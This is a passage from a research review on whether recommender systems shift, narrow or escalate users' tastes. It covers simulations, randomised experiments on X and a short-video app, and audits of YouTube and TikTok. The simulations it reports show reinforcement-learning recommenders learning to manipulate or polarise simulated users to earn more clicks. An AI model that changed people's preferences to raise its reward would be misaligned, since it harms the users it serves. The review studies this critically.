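The long-horizon policy got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by shifting users' tastes to those that were easiest to satisfy. The items those users ended up choosing would have been worth nothing to them under their original tastes. The myopic policy shifted tastes in the same direction, but less far. On the total score, the long-horizon policy was 35% worse than the myopic policy, which was 40% worse than the penalised one.

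The 40% gap partly reflects the scoring, because the penalised policy trained on the same total that the team used to judge it. The 35% gap is better evidence, since neither of those policies trained on the total. But Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate. The results also don't show that long horizons are harmful in themselves, since a myopic policy trained on the penalised reward totalled 12.90, less than the long-horizon policy with the same reward.

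A company can't observe users' true preferences, so it would have to train and judge its recommender on the learned user model. When the team did this, the model correctly ranked the penalised policy above the unpenalised one. Its estimate of the penalised policy's total was close, at 15.15 against a true figure of 15.52. It was much less accurate for the unpenalised policy, which most needed checking, estimating a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

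### Safe shifts and the random feed

Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" in preferences, changes they trust not to be especially harmful, rather than trying to define a good change. They treat large departures from these shifts as a reason to investigate. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural" change that would occur without a recommender's influence. Ideally, this would be how someone's tastes developed if they could see everything available and choose freely. Nobody can collect such data, so the researchers use a random feed instead.

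A random feed removes the recommender's influence but still reflects what creators choose to upload. The simulated items were spread evenly around the circle, whereas uploads to a real app are not balanced in this way. If a fifth of uploads were dieting videos, a fifth of the random feed would be too, and any resulting taste for dieting videos would count as natural. Even with balanced content, the random feed drew most of the simulated users towards the weaker peak at 80°. The method can also penalise welcome changes. If Ana discovers jazz through her recommendations and would not have done so on a random feed, her new taste counts against the recommender. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution.

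Retention adds another difficulty. Few people would keep using a random feed, and it can't serve as a baseline for someone's tastes six months later if they would have deleted the app in the first week. Carroll and colleagues' users have to choose something from every slate and can't quit. In Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, simulated users could leave, and all 1,000 who got random recommendations had left by the 80th recommendation.

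### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) studied recommenders that change people's opinions to get more clicks later. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering when, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

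The simulation had five users, from "strong left" to "strong right", and three news sources: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. The strong-left user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. The recommender chose a source for each of 30 posts and received one point per click, with a discount factor of γ = 0.999. Its only inputs were how many posts it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked.

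The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action in each state and updates the estimate after every step. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the simple version, which provably converges on the best policy. The neural-network version that large platforms would need has no such guarantee. Their experiment therefore shows which policy earns the most reward with these users, but not whether a commercial system would find it.

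With left-wing users, the recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For about the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. It then spent the second half on left-wing posts, which the users now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist user, it followed the user's existing preferences.

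The middle phase increases total clicks because of a rule that the researchers gave the simulated users. Whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts in the same way. Suppose each opposing post multiplies the chance by 1.1. Seven of them raise the strong-left user's chance from 40% to the limit and get 0.7 clicks on average. The other 23 posts, all left-wing, then get 17.25 clicks on average, for a total of about 18, compared with 12 if all 30 posts were left-wing.

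Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, and they call their version greatly simplified. In their simulation the effect never wears off, and no user leaves in annoyance. The rule built polarisation into the simulation, and the algorithm learned from clicks alone which users to polarise, in which direction and when. It applied the same strategy to four users who were not in its training.

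A cruder policy earned similar rewards by recommending ten posts at random and then recommending only from whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the algorithm kept converging on tampering even though a less manipulative policy earned nearly as much reward. The small difference also means that a company in this simulated world would lose little by giving up tampering. The experiment demonstrates preference shift followed by narrowing, but not escalation, because the posts from each source never become more extreme.

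### When extreme users are not worth more

Sparr built on an earlier version of this experiment and got a different result. Users have a political position between −1 and +1. Nearby content pulls them towards it, and distant content pushes them away. They lose satisfaction whenever they don't click, and may quit if it falls too low. Sparr trained one recommender to earn a point for every click and lose a point if the user quit. On average it recommended no far-left or far-right content, and users with extreme views became rarer, although the left and right groups drew somewhat further apart.

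Sparr trained another recommender that was rewarded only for clicks on far-left or far-right content. It moved most users to the two ends of the political scale, often by showing them material they agreed with first and more extreme material once they were engaged. About half of the centrists quit, but only 18% of all users did, compared with 15% under the ordinary recommender. Being free to leave therefore did little to protect users from a recommender whose rewards favoured polarising them.

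The ordinary recommender had no such incentive, because in Sparr's model the chance of a click depends on how close the content is to the user's position, so a user at −0.8 yields no more reward than one at −0.2. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, polarised users click more often, and in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users are easiest to please near 270°. In all three, whether the recommender pushed people towards a new state depended on whether that state was more rewarding, as in the invented example of Ana.

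### The amplification paradox

In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) ran another simulation, this time with fixed preferences, to test how much the results depend on how users choose. They wanted to explain why automated accounts on YouTube were recommended increasingly extreme videos, while the records of real viewers suggested that people mostly reached such videos by other routes.

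One simulation had 600 users, arranged from left to right, and 600 items on five topics from Far Left to Far Right. The two extreme topics had 75 items each and appealed strongly to only a few users. The recommender used collaborative filtering, which suggests items that people with similar histories have consumed. It offered 20 items at a time and had no long-term objective.

In one test, users picked from each list at random, as a simple automated account might. For those who began with a single Far Right item, about 13% of recommendations were Far Right at first, close to that topic's 12.5% share of the catalogue. This rose to about 17% by the twentieth step. Far Left and Far Right recommendations also became more common for users who started with other topics.

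In the other test, users were more likely to pick items they valued. The researchers compared each user's picks from the recommendations with what that user, with the same tastes, would have picked from the whole catalogue. If Ana would have picked Far Right items 10% of the time from the whole catalogue but picked them 6% of the time from the recommendations, the system had "deamplified" them for her. Averaged over users from each starting point, the share of extreme items picked from the recommendations never exceeded the share expected from the whole catalogue. Users who began with centrist items seldom received extreme recommendations and rarely chose them.

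Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their result to an existence proof because it shows that a simple model with reasonable settings can reproduce both findings about YouTube. They did not test many other settings. Their explanation also concerns how niche a topic is rather than how extreme, and they note that harmless material such as Japanese carpentry might behave the same way.

The result undermines the assumption that a randomly clicking account shows what a typical viewer would see. It doesn't rule out user tampering, because this recommender had no long-term goal and couldn't change the users' tastes, which were fixed. The averages also provide little information about the few users who already value extreme material. Someone who enjoys one such item in ten at the start of the simulation still enjoys one in ten at the end, whereas the fear about real feeds is that the proportion grows.

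### Sensitive content in films and fan fiction

Offline tests use people's real choices, so researchers don't have to invent anyone's tastes. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) combines about 23 million film ratings with content warnings from the website Does the Dog Die?, where users vote on whether a film contains gore, a parent's death or any of 135 other things. It also includes 46 million "kudos", or likes, for stories on the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, along with 36 kinds of warning.

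For each of 1,000 people per collection, they generated 100 recommendations at random, 100 by popularity and 100 with a personalised algorithm. They then compared the share of recommendations carrying a warning with the share in the person's own history. For example, if 25% of the films Ana liked contain gore and 20 of her 100 recommendations do, the share of films with gore is 20% lower in her recommendations than in her history.

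Recommending popular items amplified warnings most for films, while random selection amplified them most for fan fiction. The personalised algorithms amplified them least in both collections, and on average recommended sensitive material less often than people had chosen it for themselves. This counts against the idea that learning someone's tastes is enough to fill their feed with disturbing content.

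However, the personalised algorithms were not very good at learning tastes. Kovacs and colleagues measured accuracy by hiding some of the works people had liked and counting how many appeared in the recommendations. In a test on a tenth of the fan fiction, the personalised lists of 100 were barely more accurate than random lists and far less accurate than lists of popular works. The personalised lists may have contained fewer warnings partly because they missed what readers enjoyed. For films, "popular" meant a high average rating rather than a large audience.

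The test covers only one list per person, so it can't capture how a list might change someone's tastes and, through them, the next list. Warnings record that something is present, not how intense it is, and the film warnings include "Does someone fart or spit". Kovacs and colleagues stress that some people seek out material that others want to avoid. In a sample of fan-fiction readers, 73% interacted more with works labelled as pornography than with other works.

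### A remedy for users in crisis

Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, used a simulation to test a remedy. Their method, RankAid, adjusts an ordinary recommender's scores when a user shows signs of suicidal thinking:

new score = relevance − α × v × risk + β × v × comfort

with a minimum of 0. Here v is the user's vulnerability, from 0 to 1, and α and β set the strength of the penalty and the bonus. A language model, instructed to act as a clinical psychologist, rated the risk and comfort of each film in a public collection from its title, genres and synopsis. It gave the thriller *Copycat* 0.70 for risk and 0.30 for comfort, and *Toy Story* 0.05 and 0.85.

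Suppose *Copycat* and *Toy Story* have relevance scores of 0.80 and 0.60 for one user. With α and β at 0.2, as in the main test, *Copycat* stays ahead when v is 0. When v is 1, its score falls to 0.80 − 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.72, and *Toy Story*'s rises to 0.60 − 0.01 + 0.17 = 0.76.

As Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues raised v from 0 to 1, the share of harmful films in the top ten fell from 9.2% to zero, reaching zero by v = 0.56. The share of comforting films rose from 53% to 97%. Ranking accuracy fell by almost a third, from 0.220 to 0.150 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though they describe the loss as slight.

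The test shows that the formula can remove films the language model labels harmful, but not that removing them helps anyone, because the same model's labels determined both the penalty and the measure of success. The test also used values of v set by hand, whereas a platform would have to infer v from behaviour and would sometimes be wrong. The simulated user never responded to the films, so the test included no worsening crisis or recovery. Films labelled harmful made up 18% of the collection but only 9.2% of the unadjusted recommender's recommendations, so even without the formula it wasn't trapping people in harmful content.

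### Checking simulated users against real ones

Simulator results would be better evidence about deployed systems if the simulated users had been shown to behave realistically. KuaiSim draws on real short-video logs, but *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) reports that its click responses varied little between users, while likes depended more on individual preferences. If simulated users all click similarly, a test based on clicks could miss a recommender that escalates only with the most susceptible people.

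Some researchers now use language models as simulated users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), which studies narrowing, each simulated user has a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on what it has seen. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) also gives its simulated users a realistic daily routine, and checks them against the outcomes of 55 real experiments on food recommendations. This is a much stronger test than judging whether their behaviour looks plausible. But even if they correctly predict which version of a food app gets more engagement, their tastes may not change over months as real users' tastes do.

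Simulated users are particularly weak for testing retention. *Wrong Together* (2026) cites research that found simulated users more cooperative than people and identified a "disengagement deficit" across several families of language model. If simulated users give up on a bad feed less readily than people do, a simulation will underestimate how many users an escalating recommender would lose and make escalation look more profitable than it is. Running the test on several language models may not expose the error, because they can all share it.

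## Randomised experiments with real users

A platform can avoid unrealistic simulated users by testing two versions of a feed on real people. If Ana watches many dieting videos and her feed shows her many of them, her records can't show whether the feed created her interest or followed it. But if the platform randomly assigns a large number of people to the two versions, both groups start with nearly the same mixture of tastes, so a later difference between them must come from the versions or from chance. People's tastes may change during the test, but any difference between the groups in how they change is part of the algorithm's effect.

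A randomised experiment can miss most of a long-term effect if it ends too early. Most online experiments last two weeks or less, according to a survey of 13 organisations cited by Sigerson and colleagues. If an effect on daily users takes a month to reach half its eventual size, as is typical on social media, and grows along a smooth exponential curve, a one-week test captures 15% of it, a two-week test 28% and a three-month test 88%. *Breaking the Loop* (2026), which compares ways of recommending newer and less familiar songs on YouTube Music, acknowledges this problem. Its experiments ran for two weeks at most, which is too short to show whether discovering new music makes people stay. A two-week test would also show almost no change in a feed that took three months to become harsher.

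### A bedtime campaign that backfired

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, most under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the results in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

From 29 April to 6 May, the platform added a bonus to the clips' ranking scores for a random 10% of its users. The bonus applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped once a user had received one of the clips, so it added at most one clip to a feed of about 400 videos a day. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group, all of them active on the first day. Before the campaign, the two groups were almost identical in age, gender, location, phone type and time spent on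 the app.

About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign, the first group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher.

Those averages include the many people who never received a reminder. To estimate the effect on people who received one because of the bonus, the team divided the difference in use by the difference in exposure, which was 16.2 percentage points. By this estimate, one short clip raised late-night use by 93% and total use by 13.5%. These effects are very large for such a small change, and the estimate assumes that the bonus affected use only through the clips.

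The bonus ended with the campaign, but the difference in late-night use did not.

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.82% | +2.07% |
| 1 week after | +6.93% | +0.86% |
| 4 weeks after | +4.95% | +0.94% |
| 6 weeks after | +4.80% | +0.85% |
| 8 weeks after | +3.60% | Not significant |

The figures for the campaign week differ slightly from the headline ones because this analysis counts each person once a week instead of once a day. This is more reliable, since treating eight days of one person's use as separate observations exaggerates the precision of the results. The late-night increase is clear in every week, but the increase in total use was significant only at the 10% level in three of the first six weeks after the campaign. From the seventh week, it was indistinguishable from zero.

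Two checks suggest that the bonus worked as designed. Viewing of live streams, to which the bonus did not apply, stayed the same. So did total use among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign. However, the campaign could have influenced who stayed off the app at night, so the team also examined people who had avoided those hours in the week before it began. Their late-night use was about 2% lower with the bonus, though the difference was only marginally significant. The reminders may have slightly discouraged late-night use among people who had no such habit.

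### What the recommender may have learned

Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to "forced exploration". A recommender that underestimates someone's taste for celebrity videos shows them few such videos, so it collects little evidence of its mistake. The campaign made it show one anyway, and the user's reaction supplied the missing evidence. In the team's model, the platform revises its estimate of a taste as follows:

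new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true taste

where ω is the weight of the new evidence. Because updating has a cost, the platform changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than a set threshold.

Suppose Ana's true taste for celebrity videos is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the platform's estimate is 0.3, and the threshold is 0.1. With ordinary viewing, ω is 0.1, so the estimate rises by 0.03, which is below the threshold, and the feed stays the same. If her reaction to the reminder raises ω to 0.5, the estimate rises by 0.15, which is above the threshold, and the platform shows her more celebrity videos even after the bonus ends. She then watches more because the feed suits her better.

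Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations for games rose from 3.92% to about 4.07%. The shares for anime and sports also rose, while those for news, books and cars fell. The categories that rose most tended to be those that celebrity fans already saw before the campaign.

The proportion of recommended videos that people played rose in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. If the clips had also acted as advertisements that made people want more celebrity entertainment, the proportion should have risen for celebrity-related videos in particular. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category.

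This evidence is indirect, because the team could see the feeds but not the system's estimates of people's tastes. The model also predicts the largest changes among people whose feeds had contained a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates were consistent with this, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The share of celebrity videos rose only from 2.03% to 2.04%, or about one extra video every three weeks in a feed of 400 a day. This increase is unlikely to explain a lasting rise in late-night use, so most of the effect would have to come from better choices within categories or from something else.

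Habit is one possible explanation, since people who stay up late one week may do so the next. It could also explain some of the changes in the feed. If late-night feeds already contained more games and less news than daytime ones, people who stayed up later would see more games without any update to the recommender. Luo and colleagues argue against habit because they would expect it to repeat old viewing patterns rather than change the feed across 38 categories, but this argument is weaker if feeds vary by time of day.

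Some of the recommender's learning may also have spread to the control group, because the platform trains shared models on everyone's data. That would make the measured effects too small.

Whatever the mechanism, the experiment is strong evidence that use increased during the hours the campaign was meant to protect, and it shows small changes in the mix of topics. It doesn't show escalation, because the team didn't measure how intense the videos within each topic were. The team didn't measure sleep or wellbeing either, so the extra viewing could have given users pleasure, deprived them of rest, or both.

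The platform ranked videos by predictions such as viewing time, likes and shares, and Luo and colleagues do not describe a separate reward for returning. If their explanation is right, an ordinary engagement-based recommender can sustain heavier use for weeks just by updating on what people watch. In Saig and Rosenfeld's model, suggesting breaks raised use because rest restored people's interest. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, use rose during the campaign, which suggests a different cause.

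### Twenty-three minutes of slanted video

Platforms automatically log how people use them, but measuring a change in belief requires a survey. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. The first was about gun control and the others were about the minimum wage.

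In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations, for up to five videos in total. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, while moderates began with one from a randomly chosen side. The team randomly assigned people to either balanced lists, with two videos from each side, or slanted lists, with three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other side. The videos and the links between them came from YouTube. People watched for 23 minutes on average.

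Compared with balanced lists, slanted lists raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Random clicking would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so much of the change may reflect which videos were available. With slanted lists, one group of moderates watched for 7.3 minutes longer after a liberal opening video, but another watched for 4.9 minutes less after a conservative one, so recommending more of the same does not always keep people watching.

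Participants' policy views hardly changed. The team scored these views from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and compared the effects of slanted and balanced lists in four groups per experiment. Only two of the twelve comparisons showed a significant shift, both in the third experiment. The shifts were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who began with a conservative video. The experiments could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04, so large immediate effects are unlikely.

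Those experiments tested narrowing towards one side of an issue. They did not test escalation, because the recommendations Liu and colleagues collected from YouTube did not become more extreme. After an extreme video, the next recommendations were on average slightly more moderate. The team therefore created escalating sequences for the fourth experiment, in which participants watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed at the same level of extremity or became steadily more extreme. The escalating sequences had no detectable effect on attitudes compared with the constant ones. Among moderates, whether the videos were liberal or conservative mattered more than whether they escalated.

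The fourth experiment is valuable because it randomised escalation. But participants could not choose their videos, and the team measured opinions at the end of one session, so the result doesn't show whether harsher videos would bring people back the next day. People may also respond differently to videos about self-harm or dieting than to arguments about wages. Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't rule out effects from months of exposure or on a small, susceptible group. Unlike a real feed, their recommendations also didn't adapt to each person's viewing history.

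### Angrier posts on X

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured intensity by asking readers about it. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter (now X) users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts from the engagement-based feed and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order.

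Each person judged both sets of posts, so differences in taste between people can't explain the results, even though the team did not assign people to different feeds. The table gives the difference between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts only | +0.75 |
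| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this, political posts only | −0.18 |

If the anger ratings followed a bell curve, the average post in the engagement-based feed would be angrier than about 68% of posts in the chronological feed. Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall but liked its political choices less. Twitter's own experiments, however, had found that engagement ranking increased time on the platform.

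Readers reported that the algorithm made them feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the three negative emotions to decrease. They reasoned that platforms choose algorithms partly for retention, and that pleasant feelings would encourage people to return. The result is a reason not to assume that people return only to feeds that make them feel good, though the team did not measure whether these readers returned.

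The team also re-ranked about twenty posts for each person by how much that person wanted to see them. The top ten contained less anger and hostility, mainly because they included fewer posts from the person's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by what people said they wanted may therefore have narrowed the range of political views they saw.

These comparisons cover one moment, so they show that the ranked feed was more intense, not that it became more intense over time. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, and did assign them to feeds at random. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users to keep either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

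Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect on views. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this is because the algorithm introduces people to accounts that they keep following after it is turned off. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end of the experiment, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

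This resembles stickiness, although people could have unfollowed the accounts if they had lost interest. It also means an experiment can miss a lasting effect if it only switches an algorithm off. The algorithm did not significantly change people's hostility towards the other party or their life satisfaction. The longer exposure, the personalised feeds or the platform itself may explain why the results differ from Liu and colleagues', but these two studies aren't enough to tell which.

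### When quality pays off later

Some of the best evidence for retention goals comes from companies that gave up short-term engagement for better content. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 specialists, with seven major platforms represented. It defines a quality signal as a score that an item gets whoever is viewing it, such as a prediction that it is clickbait. Many participants had found that low-quality material often attracted more engagement, but they generally believed that many quality signals raised long-term retention.

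Their main examples are the Facebook and YouTube tests described earlier, in which safeguards or demotions looked harmful at first but beneficial later. The published evidence for both is thin. Facebook's one-month result comes from a leaked document. Its two-year result comes from a 2023 book, and Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the size of that effect. The YouTube result comes from an executive's account in a 2018 book.

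Sigerson and colleagues' 2026 review adds several other tests that compare early and later results.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher than in the control group after a year |
| Bing deliberately made search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining searches | People came back less often |
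| YouTube made home-page recommendations more varied | More people watched each day | The gain grew over more than four months |
| Pinterest tested badges | Daily users rose by 7% | The gain shrank to 2.5% |

The Bing test shows how a short-term measure can mislead, because extra searches could look like greater interest when people were only struggling to find what they wanted. In the YouTube test, variety brought more people back, which is evidence against narrowing recommendations to retain users, at least on a home page. Pinterest's badges also had a lasting benefit for the company, but a gain in daily users does not in itself show that people benefited.

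A more recent test at Pinterest, from late April to late June 2025, also found a delayed response. Jiang and colleagues rewarded Pins that people later returned to, and taps on saved Pins rose by more over seven days than on the day of saving. The measure doesn't show whether those later visits were useful.

These examples may make reversals look more common than they are. Sigerson and colleagues' participants thought that published work overrepresents reversals because they are more interesting. Engagement ranking also increases retention. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that people on chronological feeds used their services substantially less, even after months or years. In three-month experiments in 2020, chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. They also increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20%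 on Instagram, partly because the usual ranking includes quality signals as well as predicted engagement.

Asking people about individual posts may also help. Several platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found that at least one model of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but they knew of no clear public evidence. Bakhshi and colleagues later provided some from a test at Meta, although the test lasted only 14 days.

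Effects on wellbeing are much harder to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Under Chou's sample-size formula, an experiment needs about 4,900 survey answers per group to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 123,500 to detect one of 0.01.

A change can seriously harm a few users while barely moving the average. If it lowered wellbeing by half a standard deviation for 2% of users and affected no one else, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for most people but harmful to someone with an eating disorder. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 about a major ranking change and found no difference in general wellbeing compared with a six-month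 control group. That result makes a large average effect unlikely but provides little evidence about effects on small groups.

### An experiment on the horizon

None of these experiments changed how far ahead a recommender plans. Kuaishou's live test of RLUR included a reward for users returning, but it replaced the whole learning method and measured only visits and visitors. To isolate the effect of the planning horizon, a company could randomly assign people to versions of one recommender that use the same candidate videos and rewards and differ only in the session-to-session discount factor, for example 0, 0.5 and 0.95. Each version would have to train only on its own users' data, because otherwise data from one version would influence the others.

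To measure escalation, reviewers would rate each video's intensity within topics such as dieting or self-harm, without knowing which version of the recommender had chosen it. The company would measure narrowing by each topic's share of the feed, stickiness by how long a topic remained after people began to skip it, and heavier use by how often people visited. Surveys could cover sleep, regret and wellbeing, with separate results for the people who had seen the most intense material.

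The test would need to last several months, and the company would need a way to withdraw any version that proved harmful. The company could then give every group the same feed for a few weeks. If people from the long-horizon group still chose more intense videos than the others, the recommender would have changed their tastes as well as their feeds.

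## Audits with automated accounts on YouTube and TikTok

Only the company that runs a feed could carry out that experiment. Outsiders can run a more limited test, an automated account audit, in which scripted accounts watch videos by a fixed rule while researchers record what the platform recommends. Because a script has no tastes that could change, any change in its feed comes from the platform's response to the script, the supply of videos, or chance.

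### How an audit runs

Researchers first seed an account by giving it a history that signals an interest. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), each account searched for phrases on an assigned topic and watched 25 matching videos. The seeded account then scrolls through its feed, following a rule about which videos to watch. In this audit, it watched, liked and bookmarked videos that matched its interests and skipped the rest after a second or two. A program records every recommendation, and people or a language model label them by topic, political side or harm.

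An audit is informative only if the platform personalises the feed for a script as it would for a person. Le Merrer and colleagues checked this on YouTube in early 2022 with accounts that watched only children's channels. They labelled each recommendation by looking it up on YouTube Kids, which gives an age band for every video it carries. The share of recommendations suitable for children rose from about 6% to 58%, with nearly all of the change in the first three videos, which shows that a feed can narrow after very little viewing. There was no such change for accounts that watched random videos.

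Harm is much harder to label than age. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, tested four language models on 300 videos labelled by native speakers. The best model's agreement with the speakers had a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such errors matter less when researchers compare two accounts labelled in the same way than when they report what percentage of a feed is harmful.

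### One search, three different feeds

The rule that automated accounts follow when viewing videos can determine an audit's result. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week in January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for expressions of distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half searched for help, using phrases such as "depression help". Each account then scrolled through 40 videos a day under one of three viewing rules.

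| Viewing rule | Time on mental health videos | Time on other videos | Mental health share of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | About 32 seconds | About 7 seconds | About 45% |
| Passive | 6–8 seconds | 6–8 seconds | 16–20% |
| Avoidant | About 7 seconds | About 32 seconds | 11–13% |

All the accounts began with similar feeds on the first day, but the engaged accounts went on to see about 18 mental health videos a day and the avoidant accounts about five. The difference came only from the rule each account followed. Someone reporting only on the engaged accounts would describe a feed that fills up with mental health videos, while someone reporting only on the avoidant accounts would describe one that mostly drops them.

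The wording of the search had little effect on the number of mental health videos but affected their content. Among engaged accounts, those that had searched for help received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while those that had expressed distress received more potentially harmful videos than supportive ones. The largest groups of potentially harmful videos were "toxic positivity" and self-diagnosis, but the category also included some videos about suicide and self-harm.

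The engaged accounts' feeds narrowed. Jamie and colleagues also see stickiness in the avoidant and passive accounts, because mental health videos never disappeared from their feeds, and they conclude that one search has a lasting effect on recommendations. The evidence for this is weak. Every account had searched for mental health terms, so there was no comparison account to show how many such videos TikTok recommends without a search. The avoidant accounts also spent seven seconds on each video before leaving, which is only a mild signal of rejection.

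Saffari and Pierri's results suggest that the effect of a search fades faster. Their accounts in France, Italy and Sweden scrolled, searched for keywords related to harm, and scrolled again. Between 35% and 56% of the search results were harmful, usually well above the share in the feed before the search, but the increase was temporary. The share could be high even before a search. When accounts registered as 19-year-olds in Italy only scrolled passively, the model labelled 48.6% of videos harmful, though this figure depends heavily on the model's imperfect classifications.

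### YouTube: from untrained to trained accounts

The debate over YouTube began with audits that used accounts with no viewing history. Haroon and colleagues summarise two of them, both published in 2020, in a 2022 preprint. Manoel Horta Ribeiro's team found that about 5% of the paths through YouTube's recommendations led from moderate to extreme channels, while Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev put the figure at 16%. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, notes that many studies of this kind simulated random clicks through the links between videos and did not account for personalisation. They mapped where a new user could end up, which may differ from what YouTube would recommend to someone who had watched political videos for months.

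Audits that predate YouTube's 2019 algorithm change are out of date. YouTube said the change cut the watch time of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50% to 70%.

For their published study, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 accounts, each assigned one of five political positions from very left to very right. To train each account, they had it watch 100 videos from its own side for 30 seconds each. They then recorded the account's homepage and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row.

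The homepage recommendations had narrowed, with the top one being very right-wing for 65.5% of the very-right accounts and very left-wing for 58% of the very-left ones. As the very-right accounts followed successive recommendations, the share of very right-wing videos rose 37%. There was no comparable increase for the very-left accounts.

Recommendations escalated very little on the team's main measure, a slant score from −1 to +1. Along the trail, the average score of very right-wing videos recommended to very-right accounts moved from +0.77 to +0.79, and that of very left-wing videos recommended to very-left accounts moved from −0.75 to −0.79. Haroon and colleagues consider these shifts too small to matter much. Their 2022 preprint had reported shifts from +0.78 to +0.83 and from −0.80 to −0.86, and had concluded that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". The two versions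 read very differently on radicalisation, although their shifts differ by only 0.02 to 0.03.

The team also had a list of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had classed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. Their share of recommendations did rise, from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of accounts received at least one such recommendation. So many accounts can be affected at a low rate because the trail is long. With a 2% chance at each of 20 steps, about a third of accounts would be recommended such a channel. The list ranges from QAnon and white-identity channels to socialist and religious conservative ones, so the increase may indicate escalation but does not measure its severity.

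### Separating the user from the algorithm

Haroon's accounts accepted every recommendation, so they show where the recommendations lead, but not whether a person who ignored them would have watched something milder or harsher. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using bots that copied real people.

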